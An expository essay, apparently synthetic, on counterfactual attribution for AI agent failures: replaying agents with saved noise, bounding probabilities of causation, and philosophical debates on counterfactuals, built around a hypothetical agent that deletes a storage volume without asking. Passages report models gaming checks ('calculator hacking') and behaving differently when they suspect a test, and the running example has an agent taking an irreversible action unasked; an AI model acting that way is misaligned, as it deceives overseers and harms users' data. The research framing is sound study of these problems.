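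Blaming a single step is also wrong when a failure needs two mistakes. For these cases Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The software starts with every step resampled, then restores the original actions one at a time and records how much each restoration raises the probability of harm. Each step's share is its average contribution over all possible orders of restoration.

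Shah tested this on an artificial model where harm occurs only if two steps both go wrong. The steps' contributions should have totalled 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when resampled. With both resampled, the probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Restoring one mistake raises it to 0.30, and restoring both raises it to 1. Each step therefore contributes 0.21 if it is restored first and 0.70 if it is restored second, an average of 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step, for a total of 0.909.

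Resampling one step at a time and adding up the effects overcounts here. Resampling the earlier mistake also resamples the later one, and this lowers the probability of harm by 0.91. Resampling only the later mistake lowers it by 0.70. These reductions add up to 1.61, but the largest possible reduction is 0.91.

In another artificial model, Shah made the middle of three steps decisive, and the point-of-commitment rule correctly selected it. These tests show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but they don't measure how well the method finds the decisive step in a real agent's run, where the answer is unknown.

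Although the software's description calls its results counterfactual, they are interventional, because resampling draws fresh noise.

### Sharing noise between branches

In the example, the listing seems important only because the agent makes its later choices with new noise. If the software resampled the listing but kept the original noise for the decision, a listing with the same content would normally lead to the same decision, and the listing's measured effect would be about zero. Shah acknowledges that isolating a step's direct effect requires common random numbers across the branches, and leaves this as future work because the branches' contexts diverge.

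A single extra token can shift the noise for everything after it, and matching the noise is even harder when the branches contain different steps. Suppose the agent originally deleted the volume at step 3 and wrote a report at step 4, but in the alternative branch it asks a human at step 3 and reads the reply at step 4. The noise recorded at step 4 helped determine the report's wording, and there is no obvious reason to reuse it for interpreting a reply. An engineer could give each step its own stream of random numbers, so that a longer message at one step wouldn't shift the noise at the next. But she would still have to decide which steps in the two branches correspond.

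To estimate averages, she can use any rule that gives each run, on its own, the right probabilities. If the branches are poorly matched, she only needs more runs. For a question about one particular run, she has to use the random numbers that the original software would have used in the alternative branch. A more convenient rule may give her a precise estimate of what the agent tends to do, but she won't learn what that run would have done.

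### Repairing a failed run

Researchers can also use replay to check a proposed explanation of a failure. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked language models to read the log of another agent's failed run, choose one step and supply a better action for it. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A program checked the final state of the shop's records, so no person or model had to judge the result.

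Canale and Soulis tested each proposed correction as follows.

1. Restore the shop to its state just before the chosen step by repeating the recorded actions, and check that every tool result matches the original exactly.
2. Carry out the replacement action, show the agent the result, and let the same agent finish the task alone. Do this five times.
3. Repeat the process five times with the agent's original action as a control.
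4. Subtract the control's success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

Canale and Soulis call the difference causal repair. The control matters because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. When they restarted failed runs at randomly chosen steps and kept the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without a control, a useless correction could have received credit for those successes.

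Where a replay starts can greatly affect the result, as one run shows. The agent had paid several refunds and then sent the customer an email that failed the check. Nine of the 13 models proposed a new email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one of five when it resent the original email. Another model changed the amount of the last refund, at step 42, and the agent failed every time. With the original refund, the agent succeeded in three of five attempts, probably because it had to write the email again and sometimes wrote a better one, so the changed refund scored −60 points.

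The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, had an average causal repair of 51.3 points over 62 failed runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 40 to 63. The scores don't support a ranking of the 13 models, because none of the 78 pairwise differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work without showing where the failure began. If an agent skipped reading the company's policy at step 5 and paid the wrong refund at step 40, someone could repair the run either by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by correcting the refund at step 40.

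Canale and Soulis's choice of runs also makes the distinction between tendencies and single cases less important. Of the agents' 792 first attempts, 124 ended in an ordinary failure. Canale and Soulis had the agents try each of those tasks twice more and dropped the ones where both new attempts succeeded. They then replayed the remaining runs from the first irreversible action and kept only those where the agent recovered on its own at most 20 percent of the time. The 62 runs they kept had an average spontaneous success rate of 3.5 percent.

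When failure is this reliable, an investigator hardly needs the original noise. Suppose the agent fails in 96.5 percent of continuations with its original action and in 10 percent with the replacement. By the bounds from the first section, the probability that the replacement would have prevented this failure is then between about 90 and 93 percent, whichever sampler is used. For the rare deletion, the bounds are 10 and 100 percent. The selection excluded half of the 124 failures. Many of these were presumably bad luck, and the original noise matters most for failures of that kind.

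Unlucky failures may also make up a larger share of all failures as agents improve. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, they found only three that it repeated in 210 attempts. It recovered from those in 60 to 80 percent of replays, so they could use none of them.

### Coins that nobody tossed

Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* quotes two stories about chance by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In one, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, but someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. One says heads and the other says tails, and one of them must be right. In the other story, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thinks we would say that neither of them is right, unless some further fact settles the matter.

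Stalnaker and David Lewis developed what is still the standard theory of counterfactuals. According to Hájek's summary in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A holds. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie as most similar, so if the coin lands heads in some of them and tails in others, "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. Stalnaker held instead that "either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is still true, even if nothing determines which. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle.

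A saved random number can supply the further fact that Stalnaker's second story lacks. If the maintenance agent uses the same number with or without the warning, and the logged number is 0.45, anyone can work out what the agent would have done with the warning. Stalnaker and Lewis would then have nothing to disagree about. But if the warning would have made the software read a new number from a physical source of randomness, that number was never drawn, like a coin that was never tossed, and their disagreement remains.

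Hájek goes further than either of them. He argues that "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false whenever tails is possible, however unlikely. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.999999, and we conclude that the coin would land heads. We then have to say the same about each of 100 million tosses, and so conclude that all of them would land heads. But we should expect about 100 tails, and the chance of getting none is about 4 in 10^44.

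It is easy to make the same mistake about an agent by reasoning that it would not have deleted the volume because the probability was only 0.9 percent. The same reasoning would apply to each of 10,000 runs with the warning, though about 90 of them would probably end in a deletion. The probabilities support only the claim that the agent would probably have left the volume alone.

Recording the noise lets us say more about what the agent would have done, but perhaps not enough to satisfy Hájek. He thinks "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, because quantum mechanics leaves a minute chance that he would not. A computer might also malfunction during the replay, so by his standard "the agent would have asked" is false too. But he accepts that people can properly assert most of these false statements. An investigator should be satisfied with a conclusion as reliable as the claim that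 people who jump come down.

It also matters when the random number was determined. If an ordinary generator received its seed before the software read the instructions, the number followed from earlier facts that the warning couldn't have changed. If a physical device produced the number afterward, Hájek could reply that the device might have produced a different number had the warning been there. Most people would still hold the number fixed. They do the same with the coin when they say that Pearl's bettor would have lost if she had called tails, because her call doesn't influence the coin.

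Stefánsson (2017) tries to defend ordinary counterfactuals by proposing that there are basic, unobservable facts about what would have happened. An investigator with a complete log doesn't need such facts, because the recorded random number and the code already determine the answer.

Hájek also has an argument from imprecision, which recording the noise doesn't address. The phrase "if there had been a warning" doesn't specify the wording. Suppose engineers replay the agent with the same noise and 20 reasonable versions of the warning, and it asks a human in 17 cases but deletes the volume in the other three. The result is definite for each version, but not for the general claim that the agent would have asked if there had been a warning. Engineers should therefore state the exact text they tested, and try several versions before drawing a general conclusion.

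### Dawid's objection

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, the statistician Dawid (2000) raises a different objection, that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check researchers' assumptions about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary and potentially misleading for working out an action's likely effects.

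Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies to Dawid and quotes what Dawid calls Jeffreys's Law, the principle that mathematical models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can distinguish them. The two designs in the table above seem to violate it, since they give the same deletion rates but imply different numbers of deletions that the warning would have prevented. Dawid also calls it fatalistic to assume that each patient has a fixed response to a treatment not taken. Hanti Lin presents this as an argument against conditional excluded middle. The argument is that in an indeterministic world, there is no single result that a patient would have had, because the patient could have recovered or not.

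Pearl answers that the response is fixed only given everything else that affects the patient, which he represents by u in the equation y = f(x, u). He also claims that such counterfactuals are testable. Dawid had distinguished "Will aspirin help my headache?" from "Did my headache go away because I took aspirin?" According to Pearl, if the answer to the second question is yes, we can predict that aspirin will help the same person next time, and researchers can test that prediction by following people through several headaches.

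This test works only if whatever made the difference stays with the person from one headache to the next. The maintenance agent's random number doesn't persist like this, because in ordinary use the agent draws a new one each time. An agent that has deleted one volume is therefore no more likely than before to delete the next, and the two designs will look the same however long the company watches. Dawid's objection is stronger on this point than Pearl allows.

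Replay with saved noise provides the persistence that Pearl's test needs. An engineer can give the agent the same random number with and without the warning, record both results, and repeat this with many numbers. She will find no number that leads to deletion only with the warning if the choices move together, but many if the noise is independent. She can therefore tell the two designs apart by experiment, and Jeffreys's Law no longer requires them to give the same answer. However, she has only observed the warning's effect in a copy of the incident, and she has to show that the copy matches the original, using the checks described in the previous section.

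Dawid's later position allows for this. *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* is mainly about the effects of actions. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid (2021) still considers counterfactuals unnecessary for studying those effects, but accepts that people need them to establish what caused an outcome that has already occurred. He adds that the answers are partly arbitrary, and that knowing more about the problem's structure can reduce the arbitrariness but can't always remove it. The sampler's code and the recorded noise provide this kind of structure, and they can remove the arbitrariness entirely for the agent's own choice.

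### Rolling back the universe

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen used an imaginary replay to raise a problem about free will, in a passage quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing about the past determines which she will do. In each replay, the universe returns to its state just before her choice and runs again. Over more than a thousand replays, she tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Van Inwagen suggests that as we watched, we would become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance. If so, the absence of determinism doesn't seem to give her control over the choice.

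Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of such an experiment. The proportion could settle between 0 and 1, every choice could be the same, or the proportion could keep changing without settling. Engineers can run the experiment on an agent, and the result depends on what they restore. With fresh noise, the proportion of deletions settles at the agent's probability of deleting, while restoring the same noise makes every choice the same if the arithmetic is repeatable. If the proportion never settled, that would suggest something else was changing, such as a hosted model that its provider kept updating.

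Van Inwagen's replay restores everything, including the state of any random number generator. Engineers who re-run the agent with fresh noise change that state, so their re-run is not a rollback in his sense. If the agent deletes the volume in 60 percent of fresh-noise runs, they have measured how its choice varies with the noise, but they haven't shown that anything was undetermined when it made the original choice.

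In a related argument, Shabo claims in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that people who believe in undetermined free choices can't plausibly distinguish them from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as free. A language model's randomisation is open, since a few lines of code perform it. Replay can show how much those lines contributed to a choice, but not what a person would need besides chance to act freely.

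### Supposing the impossible

Someone could accept all this and still object to the phrase "had the agent chosen otherwise". The agent's action is A = f(W, U_A), where the weights and the code make up f. Once we fix these, the instructions and the noise, the action follows mathematically. Supposing that the agent did something else with all of them unchanged seems like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5. On Stalnaker's and Lewis's theory, a counterfactual with an impossible supposition is automatically true. "Had the agent asked, the customers would have kept their data" would then be true, but so would "Had the agent asked, the customers would have lost their data."

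The objection is correct if we hold everything fixed, but people rarely mean that. Often they are supposing that an input was different. "Had there been a warning" changes W, and f has a value for the new W as it does for the old one. Pearl compares this with Ohm's law, which gives the voltage across a resistor for every current, including currents that nobody has sent through it. We can also suppose that U_A was different. If the single-threshold program had drawn 0.70 instead of 0.45, it would have asked a human even without the warning.

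We can instead override the equation with the intervention do(A = ask). This doesn't suppose that the original computation gave a different result, because the result no longer determines the action. Such an intervention is physically possible, and Canale and Soulis perform one when they replace an agent's action with one that another model proposed.

These suppositions can lead to different continuations, so an investigator has to say which one she means. Suppose the agent has written a paragraph of reasoning that ends with a decision to delete the volume. If she then forces it to ask a human, its context contains an argument for deletion followed by a request for advice, and it may return to its original plan before anyone replies. If she instead reruns the paragraph with different noise until the agent itself decides to ask, its context will contain reasons for waiting, and it is probably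 more likely to wait.

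## How the environment would have responded

An investigator with the weights, the sampler and the recorded noise can work out that the maintenance agent would have asked a human if the warning had been there. But the company wants to know whether its customers would have kept their data. That depends on what the human would have said, and the log contains no reply because the agent never asked.

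### Three turns of the maintenance example

Suppose during the incident the agent deleted the volume, looked for more unused volumes and wrote a report. If the warning had been present and the noise had been the same, the agent would have started by asking, "Is this volume still in use?"

| Step | Actual run | Run with the warning | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's first action | Deletes the volume | Asks a human | Replay the agent |
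| Response | The storage service confirms the deletion | The human replies, or doesn't | The log can't help |
| Agent's second action | Looks for more unused volumes | Depends on the reply | Replay the agent with each possible reply |
| Response | The service returns a list | Depends on the second action | The log helps only if the agent makes the same request and the answer would have been the same |
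| Agent's third action | Writes a report | Depends on both responses | Replay the agent with each pair of responses |

Let h_t be everything the agent has read by turn t, and s_t the state of the environment. The agent's action is A_t = f(h_t, U_t) and the environment's response is R_t = g(s_t, A_t, V_t), where U_t is the agent's noise and V_t is the environment's. The investigator knows f and U_t, but she doesn't know g or V_t, and she may know only part of s_t. So from the second turn on, she can compute what the agent would do given any particular history, but she doesn't know which history it would have read.

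She can still learn something by trying out replies. Suppose the agent deletes the volume if the human writes "Delete it" and moves on if the human writes "Leave it". If ten minutes pass without a reply, it checks when anyone last used the volume. The log doesn't contain the result of that check, so she has to try out possible results too. Three possible responses at each of two turns already require nine runs, and a human could reply in far more than three ways. "Go ahead" and "Yes, delete it" mean the same thing but put different tokens in the context, which can change a close choice later on.

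Occasionally the investigator doesn't need to know what the human would have said, for example if the agent would have asked its question and then deleted the volume without waiting for a reply. Otherwise she has to learn about the environment some other way.

### What the harm rates allow

Suppose the company stages the same situation many times with its own staff on a test system. It forces the agent to delete in some trials and to ask in others. The simulated customers lose data in 60 percent of the trials where the agent deletes and 30 percent of the trials where it asks. In the real incident, the agent deleted the volume and customers lost data. What is the probability that asking would have prevented the loss?

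These are the numbers that the warning example used for the agent's choice, so the arithmetic is familiar, but here they describe the environment. Let p be the probability of loss after a deletion and r the probability of loss after a question. For the probability of necessity, PN, the formula that Tian and Pearl prove becomes

max(0, p − r) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − r) / p.

With p = 0.6 and r = 0.3, PN is between 0.5 and 1, the same range as for the warning.

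Two stories about the staff show that both ends of the range are possible. In both stories, 60 percent of the volumes that look unused have no backup, and deleting a volume that has no backup loses data.

- **Careless approval.** The human approves half of all requests without checking for a backup. Asking leads to a loss when there is no backup and the human approves, which happens in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of cases. In the incident there was no backup, so asking would have saved the data with probability 0.5.
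- **Over-eager clean-up.** The human always checks, and refuses if there is no backup. If there is one, then three times out of four she tells the agent to delete the volume and the backup too, to save space. Asking leads to a loss in 0.4 × 0.75 = 30 percent of cases. In the incident there was no backup, so she would have refused, and asking would certainly have saved the data.

An experiment that records only the action and the loss cannot distinguish these stories. Replaying the agent cannot either, because the agent is the same in both and deletes only what it is told to delete. A million replays covering every possible reply would determine f completely, but the interval would still run from 0.5 to 1 because both harm rates depend on g.

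Facts about the environment can narrow this range. If the trials had also recorded whether a backup existed and what the human wrote, those records would have shown the difference between the stories. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops this approach, using partial knowledge of the causal structure to rule out some patterns of response. Even the time of day could help. Suppose half the trials ran at night, when nobody was there to restore a deleted volume and the person on call tended to approve anything. At night, losses followed 90 percent of deletions and 60 percent of questions. During the day, they followed 30 percent of deletions and no questions. The overall rates are still 0.6 and 0.3, but the same formula now gives a probability of exactly 1 for a daytime incident and between 0.33 and 0.44 for one at night.

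The formula also assumes that whatever led the agent to delete didn't affect the loss in any other way. Forcing the action in the trials guarantees this, but it may not hold in the company's ordinary records. Suppose the agent normally deletes in half of all cases, and losses follow 80 percent of its deletions and 20 percent of its questions. The agent is evidently choosing to delete in the riskier cases.

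Tian and Pearl have a formula that combines such records with experiments. If the agent always asked, losses would occur in 30 percent of all cases. The cases where it normally asks contribute 10 of those 30 percentage points, so the other 20 must come from the half where it normally deletes. In that half, asking would lead to a loss 40 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for deleting. The probability that asking would have avoided an actual loss is therefore between 0.5 and 0.75.

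### What can be restored

How much an investigator can find out about g depends on what the agent was dealing with.

Deterministic software is the easiest case. Canale and Soulis tested repairs in OpsWorld, a simulated online shop where every tool's output depends only on the stored data and the request. An action that nobody took during the original run therefore has one definite result, which anyone can compute. OpsWorld also avoids the hardest part of the maintenance example, because emails go to an outbox and the agent doesn't have to wait for a customer to answer.

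Software that uses random numbers can be replayed almost as well as software that doesn't, if someone recorded the position of each random stream, as the earlier section on restoring agents explained. But a different action can change which random numbers are used for later events. In the test environment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp used, the draws that decide whether a tool call fails come from a stream shared by the whole process. If the agent made one extra call in the alternative run, it would use up a number, and later calls could succeed or fail differently. The alternative run still has a definite outcome, but whether a call fails can depend on how many calls the agent made before it.

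Live services are often software too, but the company can't restore another firm's database to its state at the time of the incident. Researchers sometimes use a language model as a stand-in for the service. *PhGPO* (2026), which trains agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, gives a model the tool's description, the request and the recent history, and the model writes a plausible result. This is convenient for training because the simulated calls have no side effects. But a plausible usage record for the volume is little help to an investigation, because the real record was in a database that the model had no access to.

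If the maintenance agent would have asked another AI agent for permission, the reply may be as determinate as the question. But only the company that holds the other agent's weights and noise can compute the reply. The two companies would have to replay their agents together, passing each new message between them in the right order. If the second agent would have consulted a third, the third agent's owner would also have to take part.

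People have no saved state. The investigator can ask the engineer who was on call what he would have said, but he now knows that the volume mattered, and he may have a reputation to protect. She can also stage the request with other engineers who don't know about the incident, but that would show how often they approve it, not how this engineer would have replied.

The physical world is hard to restore because small differences can change the outcome. *R2S-Eval* (2026) replays a real robot's recorded movements in a simulator, where a slight error in an object's position can change when the gripper touches it and make a movement that worked in reality fail. The software therefore shifts the object by up to a centimetre in each direction, varies its rotation, and tries again until the replay succeeds or eight attempts have failed. This is a crude version of Pearl's abduction step, since it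 uses the known outcome to infer an unrecorded starting position. But several positions may reproduce the success, and they could lead to different results if the robot moved differently.

### Morgenbesser's coin

Even complete knowledge of the environment may not settle whether a random event would still have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent deleted the volume at noon, and at 12:05 a random hardware fault with a one-in-a-million chance destroyed the only backup. If the agent had asked first, the human would have approved the deletion at 12:10. Asking would have made no difference if the fault would still have happened, but it would almost certainly have saved the data if the fault would again have had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

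Philosophers debate this using a case named after Sidney Morgenbesser. In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein describes a machine that tosses a coin by firing a photon at two slits, so that nothing beforehand determines the result. Lucky turns down a chance to bet on heads. His decision has no effect on the machine, and the coin lands heads. Most people say he would have won if he had bet on heads. In *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, Phillips (2007) gives another example, in which a man narrowly misses a plane that later crashes because of unexpected chance events.

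David Lewis's theory, which evaluates counterfactuals by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours, has trouble giving this answer. Among the worlds where Lucky bets on heads, those where the coin lands heads match ours in how the coin landed, but those where it lands tails match ours in that he doesn't win. In *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, Schaffer (2004) proposes counting only matches in facts that are causally independent of the supposition. The coin's result is independent of the bet and Lucky's winnings are not, so he would have won. The theory then relies on causation, which Lewis had hoped to explain in terms of counterfactuals, but this isn't a problem for an investigator who already has a causal model.

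A structural causal model has this rule built in. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* writes the case as W = B × H, where B is 1 if Lucky bets on heads, H is 1 if the coin lands heads, and W is 1 if he wins. Changing B from 0 to 1 while H stays at 1 makes W equal 1.

The result depends on which variable the modeller treats as the noise. *Counterfactuals thick and thin* describes someone who guesses heads when the coin lands tails, and defines X as whether the guess and the coin differ. If we hold X fixed instead of the coin, guessing tails would have made the coin land heads. This is absurd for a coin, but a program could work this way, and its code determines whether it does. For example, a test service might combine a random bit with the content of each request to decide whether the request fails, so the same bit would give a different result for a different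 request.

Loewenstein argues that the popular answer about Lucky is probably wrong. On her view, we go back to just before his decision, make the smallest change that leads him to bet on heads, and let events unfold from there. Nothing guarantees that an undetermined coin will land heads again, even though the bet doesn't influence it. She suspects that our intuitions come from ordinary life, where chance plays a small part. A basketball player who makes a shot that had a 99.9 percent chance of going in would almost certainly still have made it if some irrelevant detail had been different.

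Loewenstein also considers what would have happened if Lucky had pressed the machine's button himself. Schaffer's rule doesn't hold the result fixed here, because Lucky's action would have caused the toss. But the chance of heads is 0.5 whoever presses the button, so she sees no good reason to treat the two cases differently.

Loewenstein's argument does not affect deterministic software, because she accepts that in a deterministic world the coin would land the same way. It is better to hold the hardware fault fixed, because the company wants to know what difference the agent's choice made. If we redraw every later chance event, a choice seems to affect even things it couldn't influence. Still, no measurement can prove Loewenstein wrong. When the two treatments give opposite results, the investigator should report both and explain which events were held fixed in each.

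This question also arises outside quantum physics. If the deletion had made the backup disk work harder, the fault would have depended on the agent's choice, and we could not simply hold it fixed.

### Simulators as chosen models

A simulator can supply the human's reply, the service's response and the timing of the fault, but it doesn't solve the problem, because choosing a simulator means choosing g and its noise. An engineer could program either the careless-approval story or the clean-up story, and both simulators would pass any test that compared their loss rates with the company's trials. Yet asking would have saved the data half the time in one simulator and every time in the other.

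Simulators can also be wrong about the rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested how well OpenAI could predict a new model's misbehaviour from about 1.3 million real conversations. They kept each conversation up to a user's message and had the new model write the next response. For 13 comparable types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, compared with 7 for an existing test that used deliberately difficult prompts.

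Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect environment no prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. These figures are averages over single responses, whereas an investigator needs a simulator that gets one case right over many turns.

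OpenAI's shorter post about this work, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, calls tool use by agents the hardest case. The company has another model simulate the tools' responses, and gives it the original run and, where possible, the code as it stood at the time. That helps with files the original agent opened, but less with things it never looked at, and a different choice often leads to those.

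A simulator can have a bias that matters more for counterfactuals than for its usual purpose. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) examined six models that generate video of what happens when a robot moves. The models rarely missed the effects of a real contact, and their typical error was to show objects moving as if the robot had touched them when it hadn't. Such a simulator would be particularly unreliable about what would have happened if the robot had not touched an object.

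### Models that notice the simulation

The agent may behave differently in a simulated continuation than it would have in the real environment. An exact replay gives it no evidence that it is in a replay, because the network receives the same tokens and performs the same computation as during the incident. Once its action changes, though, it reads text that a simulator wrote, and an odd reply could lead it to conclude that it is in a test.

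In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of tests of their behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests the safety of models that control robots, gives some idea of how often models might suspect a test. Among dangerous tasks with readable reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19 percent of those that needed only one response and 6 percent of those where they controlled a simulated robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it appeared to suspect a test and 39 percent of the others.

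An obviously dangerous task could prompt both suspicion and care, so this gap doesn't show that suspicion made the model more careful. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but it still poured the liquid as instructed.

Starting from real records seems to make a simulation harder to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in their simulated conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. But a commenter on OpenAI's post notes that tool errors and unexpected changes, such as a file edited since the model last read it, can prompt a model to mention evaluations even in real use. An agent that has just asked about a mysterious volume may already be in such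 a situation.

An investigator can check for this by simulating a reply she already has. She can replace the storage service's real confirmation with the simulator's version, keep the agent's noise the same, and see whether the agent still looks for more volumes. If it doesn't, she has reason to distrust the simulated reply to the agent's question too.

### Assumptions and bounds

Without a simulator, the investigator can assume that asking never causes a loss that deletion would have avoided. Under this assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the probability that asking would have saved the data is exactly 0.5. The over-eager clean-up violates the assumption, as would a disk that fills up and crashes while the agent waits for an answer.

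Data can't confirm monotonicity, but Tian and Pearl show that data can sometimes refute it. Suppose the company would lose data in 30 percent of cases if the agent always asked, but loses data in only 20 percent in ordinary operation, where the agent sometimes deletes. Then there must be cases where the company would lose data if the agent asked but not if it deleted.

The other option is to report the whole interval. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* does this for agents that take many steps. In a Markov decision process, the environment is in one of a fixed set of states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The model assumes that the agent's policy is known and the environment's noise is unknown, which is also true for someone investigating a replayable agent.

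The bounds come from considering every way the noise could link each state and action to a next state. With n states and m actions, there are n^(nm) possibilities, or 10^40 for ten states and four actions. The paper proves that short formulas give the same bounds without searching through them all. For the maintenance example, the formulas give 0.5 to 1, as before. If we add the paper's assumption that the outcome that occurred becomes no less likely, a loss after asking must have a probability of at least 0.3, which narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 0.7. The added assumption rules out the clean-up story without any new evidence about the staff.

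Intervals can widen quickly over several steps. If three responses in a row each have an independent probability between 0.5 and 1 of going well, the probability that all three go well lies between 0.125 and 1. In practice, the width of the intervals depends mostly on how predictable the environment is. In a simple grid world where moves were fairly reliable, the paper's bounds on each step were 0.10 wide on average without extra assumptions and 0.08 with them. In a more random version of the same world, the widths were 0.65 and 0.55.

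The harm rates are only estimates. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to probabilities estimated from data. In the more predictable grid world, it bounds the score that a better policy would have achieved. With 10,000 simulated runs, the average bounds were 183 and 398. With a million runs, they were 241 and 389, close to the 249 and 387 that exact probabilities give. More data can't close the gap between 249 and 387, because that gap comes from not knowing how the noise works.

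Bounds can still support firm advice. Lally and colleagues search for the fewest action changes that would have achieved a target score on average, even in the worst case the bounds allow. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire on most of the alternative paths, and changing two let more than 60 percent of those paths reach the goal. When they instead assumed that the environment works like a Gumbel-max sampler, they often underestimated how many changes were necessary.

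## Attributing harm after an incident

After the maintenance agent deletes the volume, the customers who lost data will want to know whether the missing warning was to blame. Lawyers would ask whether its absence was a but-for cause, meaning one without which the harm would not have occurred. The warning could have saved the data only if it would have prompted the agent to ask a human and asking would have led to a better result.

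### From the missing warning to the lost data

The evidence so far gives separate bounds for the agent and the environment. Since the agent deleted the volume without a warning, the probability that it would have asked with one is between 0.5 and 1. Since the deletion led to a loss, the probability that asking would have prevented the loss is also between 0.5 and 1. The calculation below, which combines them, is new here and doesn't come from any of the works cited. It rests on two assumptions:

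- The warning affects the data only through the agent's choice.
- The agent's noise, U_A, is independent of the environment's noise, U_H.

Call the probability that the agent would have asked a, and the probability that asking would have prevented the loss e. The investigator has learned that the agent deleted the volume, which is evidence only about U_A, and that the deletion led to a loss, which is evidence only about U_H. The two noises therefore remain independent after she has taken this evidence into account. If the agent would still have deleted the volume, the same action would have met the same environment, and the customers would still have lost their data. So the warning helps only if the agent asks and asking works:

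P(the warning would have averted the loss) = a × e.

If nobody knows which sampler the agent used, a and e can each be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and their product anywhere from 0.25 to 1. If the investigator knows the agent used the single-threshold program but the random number is lost, a is exactly 0.5 and the product is between 0.25 and 0.5. If she also has the number, she can replay the agent with the warning, and a becomes either 0 or 1.

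| What the investigator knows about the agent | Would it have asked? | Would the warning have averted the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often it deletes with and without the warning | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 |
| The sampler, but not the random number | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| The sampler and the number, and the replayed agent still deletes | 0 | 0 |
| The sampler and the number, and the replayed agent asks | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

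The remaining range in the bottom row comes entirely from the environment. Of the two earlier stories about the staff, the one about careless approval gives 0.5 and the one about the over-eager clean-up gives 1.

The assumption that the warning works only through the agent's choice is easy to violate, because "ask" and "delete" are broad categories. The warning might change how the agent words its question. "My instructions warn against deleting volumes. Is this one still in use?" would probably get a more careful answer than "Is this volume still in use?" An investigator who stages the request with other engineers should therefore use the exact question from the replay. The warning might also lead the agent to copy the volume before deleting it. An investigator who counted this as an ordinary deletion would wrongly conclude that the warning made no difference.

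Independence could fail if something affected both noise terms. For example, heavy traffic could change how the server rounds the agent's arithmetic and also leave the on-call engineer too busy to look for a backup. This connection is probably weak in most cases, since an ordinary random number generator is unrelated to backups.

### Clearing an omission and convicting it

If the replayed agent still sends the same command at the same time, the investigator doesn't need to know anything about the human or the backups, because the environment would have received the same input. If it asks, the result depends on a reply that nobody gave. She can therefore use replay to show that an omission made no difference, but she can show that it did make a difference only as far as her knowledge of the environment allows.

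The asymmetry disappears when the alternative action is completely safe. Suppose the agent would have left the volume alone if it had seen the warning, and an untouched volume never loses data. The probability of loss under the alternative is then 0, so the lower and upper bounds on e are both 1. The replay then shows that omitting the warning caused the loss, as conclusively as it could have shown the opposite in other cases. For this reason, a safeguard that blocks deletions is often easier to judge than a warning.

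Even a faithful replay can show only that the particular warning the engineers tested wouldn't have prevented the harm. A company that wants to clear itself of blame for omitting a warning can therefore look for a reasonable one that wouldn't have worked. A court could prevent this by having the customers, or a neutral expert, choose the wording before anyone runs the agent.

Common-law courts generally decide civil cases by asking whether a claim is more likely true than not. According to the table, if the random number is lost, the probability that the warning would have averted the loss is at most 0.5, so the customers can't meet this standard.

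Suppose there are 100 such incidents. With the saved numbers, replays would show that the agent would have asked in about 50 of them, and between 25 and 50 of the losses would be due to the missing warning. Without the numbers, all 100 claims fail, so a company that expects lawsuits has a reason not to keep the numbers.

### Whether the deletion harmed the customers

The customers could ask instead whether the agent's deletion harmed them. Answering this requires comparing the deletion with some other action, regardless of why the agent chose to delete. The investigator already knows that the agent deleted the volume, so replaying its decision would not help her. If the alternative is asking a human, the probability that asking would have saved the data is between 0.5 and 1, whether or not the investigator has the random number.

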